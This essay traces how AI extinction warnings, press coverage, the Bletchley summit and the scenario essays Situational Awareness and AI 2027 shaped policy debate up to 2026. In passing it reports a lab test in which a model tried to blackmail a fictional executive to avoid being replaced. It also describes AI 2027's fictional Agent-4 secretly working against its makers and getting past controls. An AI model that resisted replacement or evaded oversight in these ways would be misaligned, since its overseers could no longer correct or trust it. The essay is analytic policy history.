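The second statement avoided this problem by specifying no mechanism, date, probability or proposal, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a priority worldwide, as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Staff at the labs issued their own petition in 2026.

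*Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a forum for effective altruists, expressed the hope that the sentence would bring existential risk from AI further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public without looking foolish. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them consider AI the most serious danger humanity faces.

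The organisers were the first to exaggerate. Their sentence compares extinction from AI with nuclear war as a priority, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk. Further down the release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also named misuse and misinformation as immediate problems.

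### What reporters added

News reports often stayed close to the wording of the open letters. The New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that AI "might one day" pose an existential threat and that more than 350 people had signed the letter.

Other outlets made choices that changed readers' impression of the letters. Fortune (2023) led its report on the pause letter with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who were two of more than 1,100 signers at the time and are not AI researchers. The subheading of Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* described large models as systems that "tend towards" AGI, a claim that is not in the letter. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent wrote for Australia's ABC that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison", although the centre had noted in its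 own press release that Meta's leaders had not signed.

In June, TIME printed "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. Editors liked such stories because they drew readers, according to *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a Freethink opinion piece by a critic of this coverage. A Guardian journalist said that his article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases. A Financial Times essay by the investor Ian Hogarth urging a slowdown in "the race to God-like AI" was the most-read story on the newspaper's website the day it came out.

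Most of these additions made the danger sound more certain or more dramatic but did not supply the missing mechanism, which readers who had seen the Terminator films could probably fill in for themselves. The closest thing to an intelligence explosion in Freethink's examples is a remark by Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker, who said in an interview that AI differs from other technologies because it might have agency and "can grow exponentially".

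### Hearings, the United Nations and Downing Street

Politicians began to talk about superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy (2023) collected examples in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Joe Biden had described an Oval Office meeting where people discussed whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". The subject had also come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. Sunak had referred to superintelligent AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, who may have influenced him more than any newspaper did.

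Sam Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 worried O'Shaughnessy more than any other hearing. Altman proposed that companies should need a licence to build very capable models, but said that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". Senators from both parties praised his candour. According to O'Shaughnessy, this focus on future systems let Altman avoid hard questions about the products his company was already selling, including about privacy and copyright. The hearing illustrates how a distraction would work, but it doesn't show that one occurred, because nobody knows whether the senators would otherwise have done anything about copyright.

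The clearest link between one of the statements and an official's decision is at the United Nations. Less than two weeks after the extinction statement, the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). His wording is closer to the press release's headline than to the sentence people had signed. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the warning as the agreed view of experts, who were deeply divided over whether AGI would harm humanity and whether it would transform society at all.

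Guterres had therefore heard the warning before he acted, and gave it as a reason at the time. Nobody can establish whether he would have made similar proposals without it. According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the pause letter to press its member states to move faster on principles for AI ethics. UNESCO already had those principles when the letter was published.

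Not all policymakers in Washington came to take AGI seriously. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often treated it as science fiction or a marketing ploy.

### Counting the coverage

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The articles were published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. A program then labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI with "semantic frames", which are standard situations with roles to fill. In a sentence about artists who warn against AI images, for example, the frame is "Warning", the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic. Two people also read 400 sentences with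 frames related to danger, half from before the release and half from after.

| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one frame related to danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Sampled danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger (two readers) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Sampled danger sentences with a very broad or unspecified threat from AI (two readers) | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |
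| Articles that mentioned AGI | About 1.9% | About 1.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives the rise in coverage as tenfold, but the monthly figures make it a little over sixfold.)

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that coverage became more cautious and even alarmist. The "Warning" frame became three times as common relative to other frames, but many of the new dangers were ordinary ones, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. AGI took up no larger a share of the coverage than before. But there was far more coverage after ChatGPT, so the number of articles that mentioned AGI rose from 15 to 100, and people who read the news in general were much more likely to come across the idea. Their collection of articles ends the day after the extinction statement, so it includes the response to the pause letter but not the magazine covers and speeches of that summer.

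Opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers also warned of near-term AI risks more often than hypothetical or existential ones. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three researchers divided up the pieces and classified each by its main argument. They found that 31 pieces warned of concrete near-term risks, 11 warned of hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 made no argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more frequent in 2023, but near-term warnings increased faster.

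Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, none of them about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces that were about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of those 11, and no computer scientist wrote any. Bruinsma and colleagues infer that academics, not politicians, were leading the Swedish debate. That may be right, but politicians who don't write opinion pieces may be working on AI elsewhere, and the numbers are small enough for one prolific professor to skew them.

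The largest of the three studies, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 12,385 articles that described harms from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. In the American articles, 37.3% dealt with social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% with malicious use, and only 20.0% with the safety and failures of AI systems themselves. This last category includes chatbots with flimsy safeguards as well as extinction, so extinction can account for only part of the 20.0%. In this category, right-leaning American outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable products. Allaham and colleagues support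 that contrast with examples but did not count how common each theme was.

None of these studies can show what caused the changes. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all arrived within four months, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Ryazanov and colleagues state that their method does not establish causality. Counting articles also cannot show what readers came to believe. Bruinsma and colleagues cite earlier Swedish research in which the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important, but that research did not examine AI. The two English-language collections contain little from behind paywalls, which limits what they can show about influence on governments. They provide much more evidence about the Daily Mail than about the newspapers that officials probably read.

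### The critics and the replies

Some of the pause letter's first critics had written a paper it cited, "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell said the letter treated "questionable ideas as a given" and called ignoring present harms a privilege. She and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. In May, after Hinton had begun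 to warn about AGI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, advised people to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science".

The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges", and listed its own work on rules for existing systems. The AI researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued for discussing both in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They are right that the two concerns are logically compatible, but the critics' claim was that attention to future harms distracts from present ones. Researchers later tested this distraction hypothesis in experiments.

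*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, asked whether the signers believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they did, it argued, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair question to put to a chief executive, but a signer could consistently believe that the danger was further off and that preparations would take years, which is roughly what Hendrycks had said in the press release.

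In June the scientific journal Nature sided with the critics in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It argued that doomsday talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

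The philosopher Huw Price thought this reckless, and within weeks he and Matthew Connelly circulated a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price's later version, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), explains the principle in its title: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He estimates that airlines have about one serious accident in ten million flights, and argues that nobody should accept a higher risk than that for the whole species. To the objection that any sufficiently frightening story would then justify any precaution, Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He adds that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss those experts with the certainty required.

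Price's principle is sound and counts against the editorial's contemptuous tone, but it doesn't weaken the editorial's two claims. Talk about a real risk can still help the companies that create it, and people can have good reason to take a danger seriously without knowing which precautions would reduce it.

O'Shaughnessy made the most detailed case against basing policy on superintelligence. He argued that predictions of it extrapolated from recent gains produced by more data and computing power, and that these gains might end as both became scarcer or more expensive. AI progress since 2023 has weakened much of this argument, but his warnings about policy don't depend on it. He feared that governments would neglect familiar problems such as privacy and discrimination, and that they would accept costly measures, such as licences that small companies could not afford. He also expected decisions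 to move into security forums like the G7, where civil society groups and poorer countries have little influence. As evidence he cited the voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

Nature's editors thought that talk of doom weakened the case for regulation, while O'Shaughnessy thought it might lead to regulation that was too heavy. Both could be right if governments wrote strict rules for future models and left present ones alone.

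Freethink's writer also complains that reporters rarely explained where the warnings came from. He or she traces them to effective altruism and the rationalist movement that grew up around Yudkowsky, and names a handful of wealthy donors who financed hundreds of organisations. The Future of Life Institute alone received more than half a billion dollars through a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Readers would have benefited from this background, and some reporters did provide it. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* described the "longtermist" philosophy behind the letter (roughly, the view that the distant future matters enormously), and Reuters mentioned that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Knowing who funded a warning doesn't settle whether it is true, however. The background also doesn't explain every signature, since many of the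 people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about misinformation and careless engineering.

### What Bletchley changed

The British government held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. O'Shaughnessy had complained beforehand that the word "safety" was often associated with fears of superintelligence, and that the organisers had chosen it over democracy, labour or human rights.

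On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* assigns developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourages them to explain how they will prevent misuse and "issues of control". It mentions privacy, bias and human rights, but not extinction or superintelligence. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* described this as an agreement that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", which is a stronger claim, since a cyberattack on a power grid could be catastrophic without threatening humanity.

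The second day produced a more specific statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that recognised the importance of working together on safety testing. China had joined the declaration but is not on the list.

The most lasting result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Sunak announced it a week before the summit and launched it there. It developed from a taskforce on large general-purpose models, for which the government had promised £100 million in April, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement.

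The choice of the taskforce's leader is better evidence that the warnings mattered. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, who had published an essay on "God-like AI" two months earlier. Ministers plainly did not consider his views disqualifying, and may have chosen him partly because of them. But he was also an experienced investor in AI companies and a co-author of a well-known annual report on the field, so he might have got the job without the essay.

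Other measures proceeded independently of the summit. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, well before ChatGPT. The White House had obtained its voluntary commitments in July 2023, and Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. The summit added a text that the US and China both accepted, a public understanding between governments and companies about testing, and a series of further summits.

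The summits did not keep their emphasis on extreme risks. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025, which its organisers called the AI Action Summit. That month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

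## Two scenario essays and their readers in Washington, 2024 to 2026

The open letters of 2023 warned of superhuman machines without explaining how anyone would get from GPT-4 to one. Two long essays later offered an explanation with dates. A former OpenAI researcher published the first in June 2024, and a team led by another published the second in April 2025. Both describe an intelligence explosion within a few years, with the United States and China racing to reach it first. By the summer of 2025, the vice president had read one of them and members of Congress were discussing superintelligence in a hearing, though they talked more about beating China than about losing control of AI.

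### A hundred million automated researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. In *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was roughly tripling each year, and that better algorithms were providing a further gain of about threefold a year. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents that could act on their own. Four years of progress had taken OpenAI from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, which would bring AI that could do the job of an AI researcher.

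Aschenbrenner continued the argument in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, which opens with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but leaves out his condition that the machine be docile. Aschenbrenner dealt with control in a later chapter. At the time, a leading lab had a few hundred researchers. He estimated that by 2027 AI companies would own tens of millions of AI chips, enough to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that these automated researchers would each soon work at ten or a hundred times human speed.

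He assumed that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of better algorithms multiply efficiency by 100,000, and he expected the automated researchers to achieve that in a year or less.

A tenfold speed-up is a fairly cautious guess, because a millionfold increase in research effort is about twenty doublings, and each would need to speed up research by only 12%. But nobody has observed research effort grow that much while the number of chips stayed the same. Aschenbrenner relied partly on colleagues at AI labs, who agreed that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. He also passed on perhaps the most compelling objection he had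 heard, from his friend James Bradbury. If extra researchers are so valuable, Bradbury asked, why do the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute so little to progress at the leading labs?

Aschenbrenner allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate. With that delay, the tenfold speed-up would come in 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

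### Why he wanted America to win

Much of the rest of the essay is about rivalry with China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that whoever led on superintelligence by a year or two could defeat everyone else as completely as the American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, when 292 coalition soldiers and at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Such a lead might even let a country destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used. He thought China was behind but could catch up by building power stations faster than America and stealing the labs' algorithms, which he considered almost unguarded.

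Aschenbrenner also presented the race as a matter of safety. He argued that a country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, while a country two months ahead could not. He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain too much by breaking it. A reader who shared his fear of uncontrollable AI therefore had a reason to want America to go faster. But officials in Beijing can follow the same reasoning. If each country tries to build a comfortable lead for the sake of safety, both may end up in the close race that he considered most dangerous.

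In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over the development of AGI. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would begin asking whether America needed an "AGI Manhattan Project", named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs, and some version of it would be running by 2027 or 2028. The labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and their core researchers would move to a secure site. He described this mainly as a forecast, but he also argued for it because he saw AGI as a weapon that no chief executive should command alone and believed that no start-up could keep out Chinese spies.

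In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Axios condensed the 165-page essay into ten takeaways and said it relied on "lots of speculation and projection". Axios also mentioned that Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the essay's thesis. He stood to gain if investors believed his forecast, though that doesn't make it wrong.

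The forum post *How did Leopold do* (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to check Aschenbrenner's main claims against evidence up to March 2026. The clearest miss was revenue. Aschenbrenner had expected a company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, and the highest figure so far was $60 billion. One reader replied that a miss by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially with some months still to go.

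### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China, proposed a national AGI programme. The first recommendation in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner had not expected Washington to consider such a programme until two years later.

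The recommendation clearly resembles the essay but does not mention it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries which first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was "racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Aschenbrenner might have said the same, but so might many people in Washington who had never heard of him. In comments under *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), on a forum for effective altruists, one reader thought the essay had probably been influential and another gave the movement some of the credit or blame for Aschenbrenner's ideas, but neither offered any evidence of a connection.

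People in Silicon Valley had also discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea to a wider public, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might secure such a programme. Helberg advised the head of the software company Palantir, so he could have heard the idea there. The essay may well have made the phrase more familiar in Washington, but the evidence for direct influence is limited to timing and shared vocabulary.

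The Commission also left out much of Aschenbrenner's case for the project. He had argued that only a government could manage the safety of superintelligence and keep it under a proper chain of command, while the recommendation was about developing the technology first. In February 2025, two commissioners discussed the recommendation in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which described a "broad bipartisan appetite" for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating the industry.

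Congress did not set up a Manhattan Project for AI, but the Energy Department repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in 2025, according to Berg and Ho of the research institute Epoch. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, they estimated that an actual project could bring forward the growth of computing power by about two years.

### A story with months in it

The second essay, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a footnoted work of fiction in which an invented American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps to create the next. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, and Eli Lifland had an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team drew on comments from more than a hundred readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people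 played the roles of companies and governments.

The plot depends on what Kokotajlo and colleagues call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in a week with AI assistance as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a good but scatterbrained coding assistant | 1.5 |
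| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better, faster and more cheaply than anyone | 4 |
| June 2027 | Hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 doing most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI that surpasses people at every part of AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, 300,000 copies at 50 times human thinking speed | 50 |

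An AI vastly better than any human researcher follows in November, and superintelligence in December.

The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which provide about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional chips, whose supply doesn't speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. The multiplier is also limited by bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirty times, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they otherwise would. The team dated each later milestone by estimating how long humans alone would take to reach it, then shortening that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. The scenario's pace of change after coding is automated was roughly their median guess, but they thought it could be about five times slower or faster.

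China starts the story behind, with about 12% of the world's computing power for AI in 2026 and a leading company, DeepCent, that trails OpenBrain by six months. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. By September DeepCent is two months behind, and OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company and ask to shut it down. Executives answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide, and the story splits into one ending where the race continues and humanity dies out, and another where the company slows down and people keep control.

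Aschenbrenner had used the Chinese threat as a reason to hurry, but in the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, it is why people ignore the warning. China even wants an arms control treaty in their story because it is losing, but American diplomats show no interest.

### The title and the forecast

The AI 2027 team wrote that they had set themselves an "impossible task" and that everything after 2026 was much less certain than what came before, though the title suggested a firmer forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, they still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later, and Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. A forecaster can think one year is the most likely and still think a later date is more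 likely than not. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the team added a note about this to the top of the page "to prevent misunderstandings".

The forecast for the superhuman coder rested on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled human. That time had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, then about every four months. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the doubling time might keep shrinking, in which case by March 2027 AI could handle tasks that take people years.

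In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the calculations. Titotal mainly criticized a version of the forecast in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, however little the AI can do at the start. Ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35, so starting with a thousandth of the ability, which adds about ten doublings, delays the result by only nine months. The assumption of shrinking doubling times therefore determines the date almost by itself. Titotal also found that parts of the published code did not match their description, and that a widely shared graph did not show what the model predicted.

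Lifland accepted several of the corrections, but he and his co-authors defended the shrinking doubling times. They argued that an AI able to do everything a human engineer can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. That is a reasonable argument for an eventual bend, but it doesn't show that the bend had already begun in 2025 or how sharp it would be.

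Kokotajlo's team revised its dates several times. In July 2025 it pushed back its median forecast for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. In December it replaced the graph and acknowledged a mistake in how it had drawn the original curve. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that the team now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Forecasters should revise their forecasts publicly, but readers who knew only the title would not have known that the dates had changed.

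Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario had held up well, crediting it with predicting the "rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026". He is hardly a neutral judge, but this was one of the scenario's more specific forecasts for 2026, and it distinguishes the story from the vaguer warnings of 2023. The scenario's later, more alarming steps are set in 2027.

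### A reader in the White House

Kokotajlo and Lifland promoted their scenario on Lawfare's podcast, where they explained the superhuman coder to lawyers and officials. The careers charity 80,000 Hours turned the scenario into a video called "We're not ready for superintelligence".

Their most important known reader was JD Vance. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast and then Vance, who said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans could find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI. He suggested that the pope could provide moral leadership on AI that the American government was not equipped to give.

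Vance certainly read *AI 2027*, whereas nobody has shown that the Commission read Aschenbrenner. It is much harder to find anything Vance did differently as a result. Three months earlier, before *AI 2027* came out, he had told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. His answer to Douthat was essentially the same as that of OpenBrain's executives in the story. *AI 2027* presents that answer as the mistake that leads to disaster, while Vance treated it as a real constraint, which it may also be.

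### The Matrix in the committee room

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI, and its *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) records what each member said. Nobody named either essay, but much of the content would have been familiar to readers of both.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the film The Matrix in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He told his colleagues that the machines were a form of AGI that had "broken loose from human control". Two sentences later he warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". These are different dangers, because nobody controls the machines in the film, while the AI he described next sounds like a tool of the Chinese state.

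Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who spoke for the AI Policy Network, said America was in two separate races. The first was for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of it no matter who built it. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk. He also suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close, an option Aschenbrenner had all but ruled out.

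Jack Clark of Anthropic, the third witness to stress the high stakes, told the committee that it might be possible to build AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described a test in which Anthropic's own model tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He called the experiment extreme and added that models from every major lab behaved similarly. Clark, too, linked his warning to the race with China, arguing that American companies could manage such risks at home but not there.

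Most of the members discussed the race. Of the 14 who spoke, 11 brought up China, and only about four raised the possibility of AI escaping its makers' control. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, wanted to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would be the superpower of the century. He asked Clark whether the analogy was sound. Clark replied that it was partly misleading, because private companies had created the technology, but that it did apply to keeping energy and computing power in America. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. He concluded that America had to win and asked whether too much attention to safety would slow it down.

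Beall's exchange with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, came closest to discussing the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. Moran understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how America could harness this while keeping it from China, and what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said the danger began once a system could build its own successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran fully agreed, compared the moment to when America became a superpower, and concluded that "we have to win this race".

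Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closer than any other member to addressing Beall's second race. She asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested the answers in writing.

The bills that members promoted at the hearing were mostly about China:

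| Bill | What it would do | Status at the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on advanced AI chips to catch smuggling | Already introduced |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models | Introduced that day |
| Remote Access Security Act | Stop China from renting restricted chips through cloud services | Introduced in the previous Congress |
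| AI PLAN Act | Require a government-wide AI strategy | Already introduced |
| AGI Safety Act | Require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people | Krishnamoorthi was working on it |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Beall had recommended it, but so had others, and its sponsors had proposed it before he recommended it and before *AI 2027* was published.

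Some legislation did address the danger of losing control of AI. In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, close to what Beall had asked for. The defence act that became law in December required the Pentagon to form a committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI. Neither measure can be traced to the hearing or to an essay. By then Congress had also heard warnings from the heads of AI companies for two years, and the companies' own test results gave legislators a reason to act that did not depend on any scenario.

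### AI as a normal technology

Less than two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival account, "AI as Normal Technology". They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and expected AI to change the economy as deeply as those did, but over decades.

They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Invention can happen quickly, but adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise their work, employees need training and regulators demand evidence, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes can kill people. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

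Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that intelligence is the right thing to worry about. They argued that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people decide how much of it to give a machine. Companies can monitor AI systems, restrict what they may do and shut them down. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this kind of supervision to make up more and more of human work. They opposed confining advanced AI to a few trusted organisations because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They preferred resilience, for example through better defences against cyberattacks, which would help whether or not superintelligence arrived.

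Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden change in hospitals or law firms, but it would not stop OpenBrain from using Agent-3 to build Agent-4. The two accounts differ over whether research inside a few data centres could produce a system powerful enough to overcome the controls around it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought ordinary controls would probably be enough, while Kokotajlo's team thought a system like Agent-4 would learn to get past them.

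In November 2025, authors from both camps published a joint statement of what they agreed on. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet and to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed. If strong AGI arrived in the near future, they agreed, it would not be a normal technology. They thought it might not arrive that decade, and that in the meantime AI could ace most existing tests and still fail at mundane tasks. Both sides considered aligning AI with human intentions an unsolved problem and thought that AI should not control critical systems. They wanted companies to be open about their work and governments to develop the expertise to follow it. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

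A legislator could have acted on most of this list without choosing between the two scenarios. The remaining disagreement was mainly about how likely strong AGI was to come soon and how much society should give up to prepare for it.

### A plan to wait until 2040

Kokotajlo's group, now called the AI Futures Project, published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

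Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown". Several companies in several countries would continue to develop more capable AI, slowly and in view of one another. They would disclose everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their safety work. The delay is meant to spread over about a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year.

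Aschenbrenner had called this kind of treaty fanciful, and his objection still applies. A country that cheated might gain a permanent advantage, so the treaty depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret project in time. The AI Futures Project proposes openness and verification to address this. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) long podcast interview with Kokotajlo is largely about how the two governments could reach such an agreement and what would probably happen if they did not.

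According to Semafor, supporters of faster AI development dismissed the plan for relying on the "doomer" idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group was "not exactly de-growthers" and that people could enjoy the benefits of AI only if they avoided the risks. The criticism was unfair in one respect, because the plan assumes that people can build superintelligence safely if they take longer.

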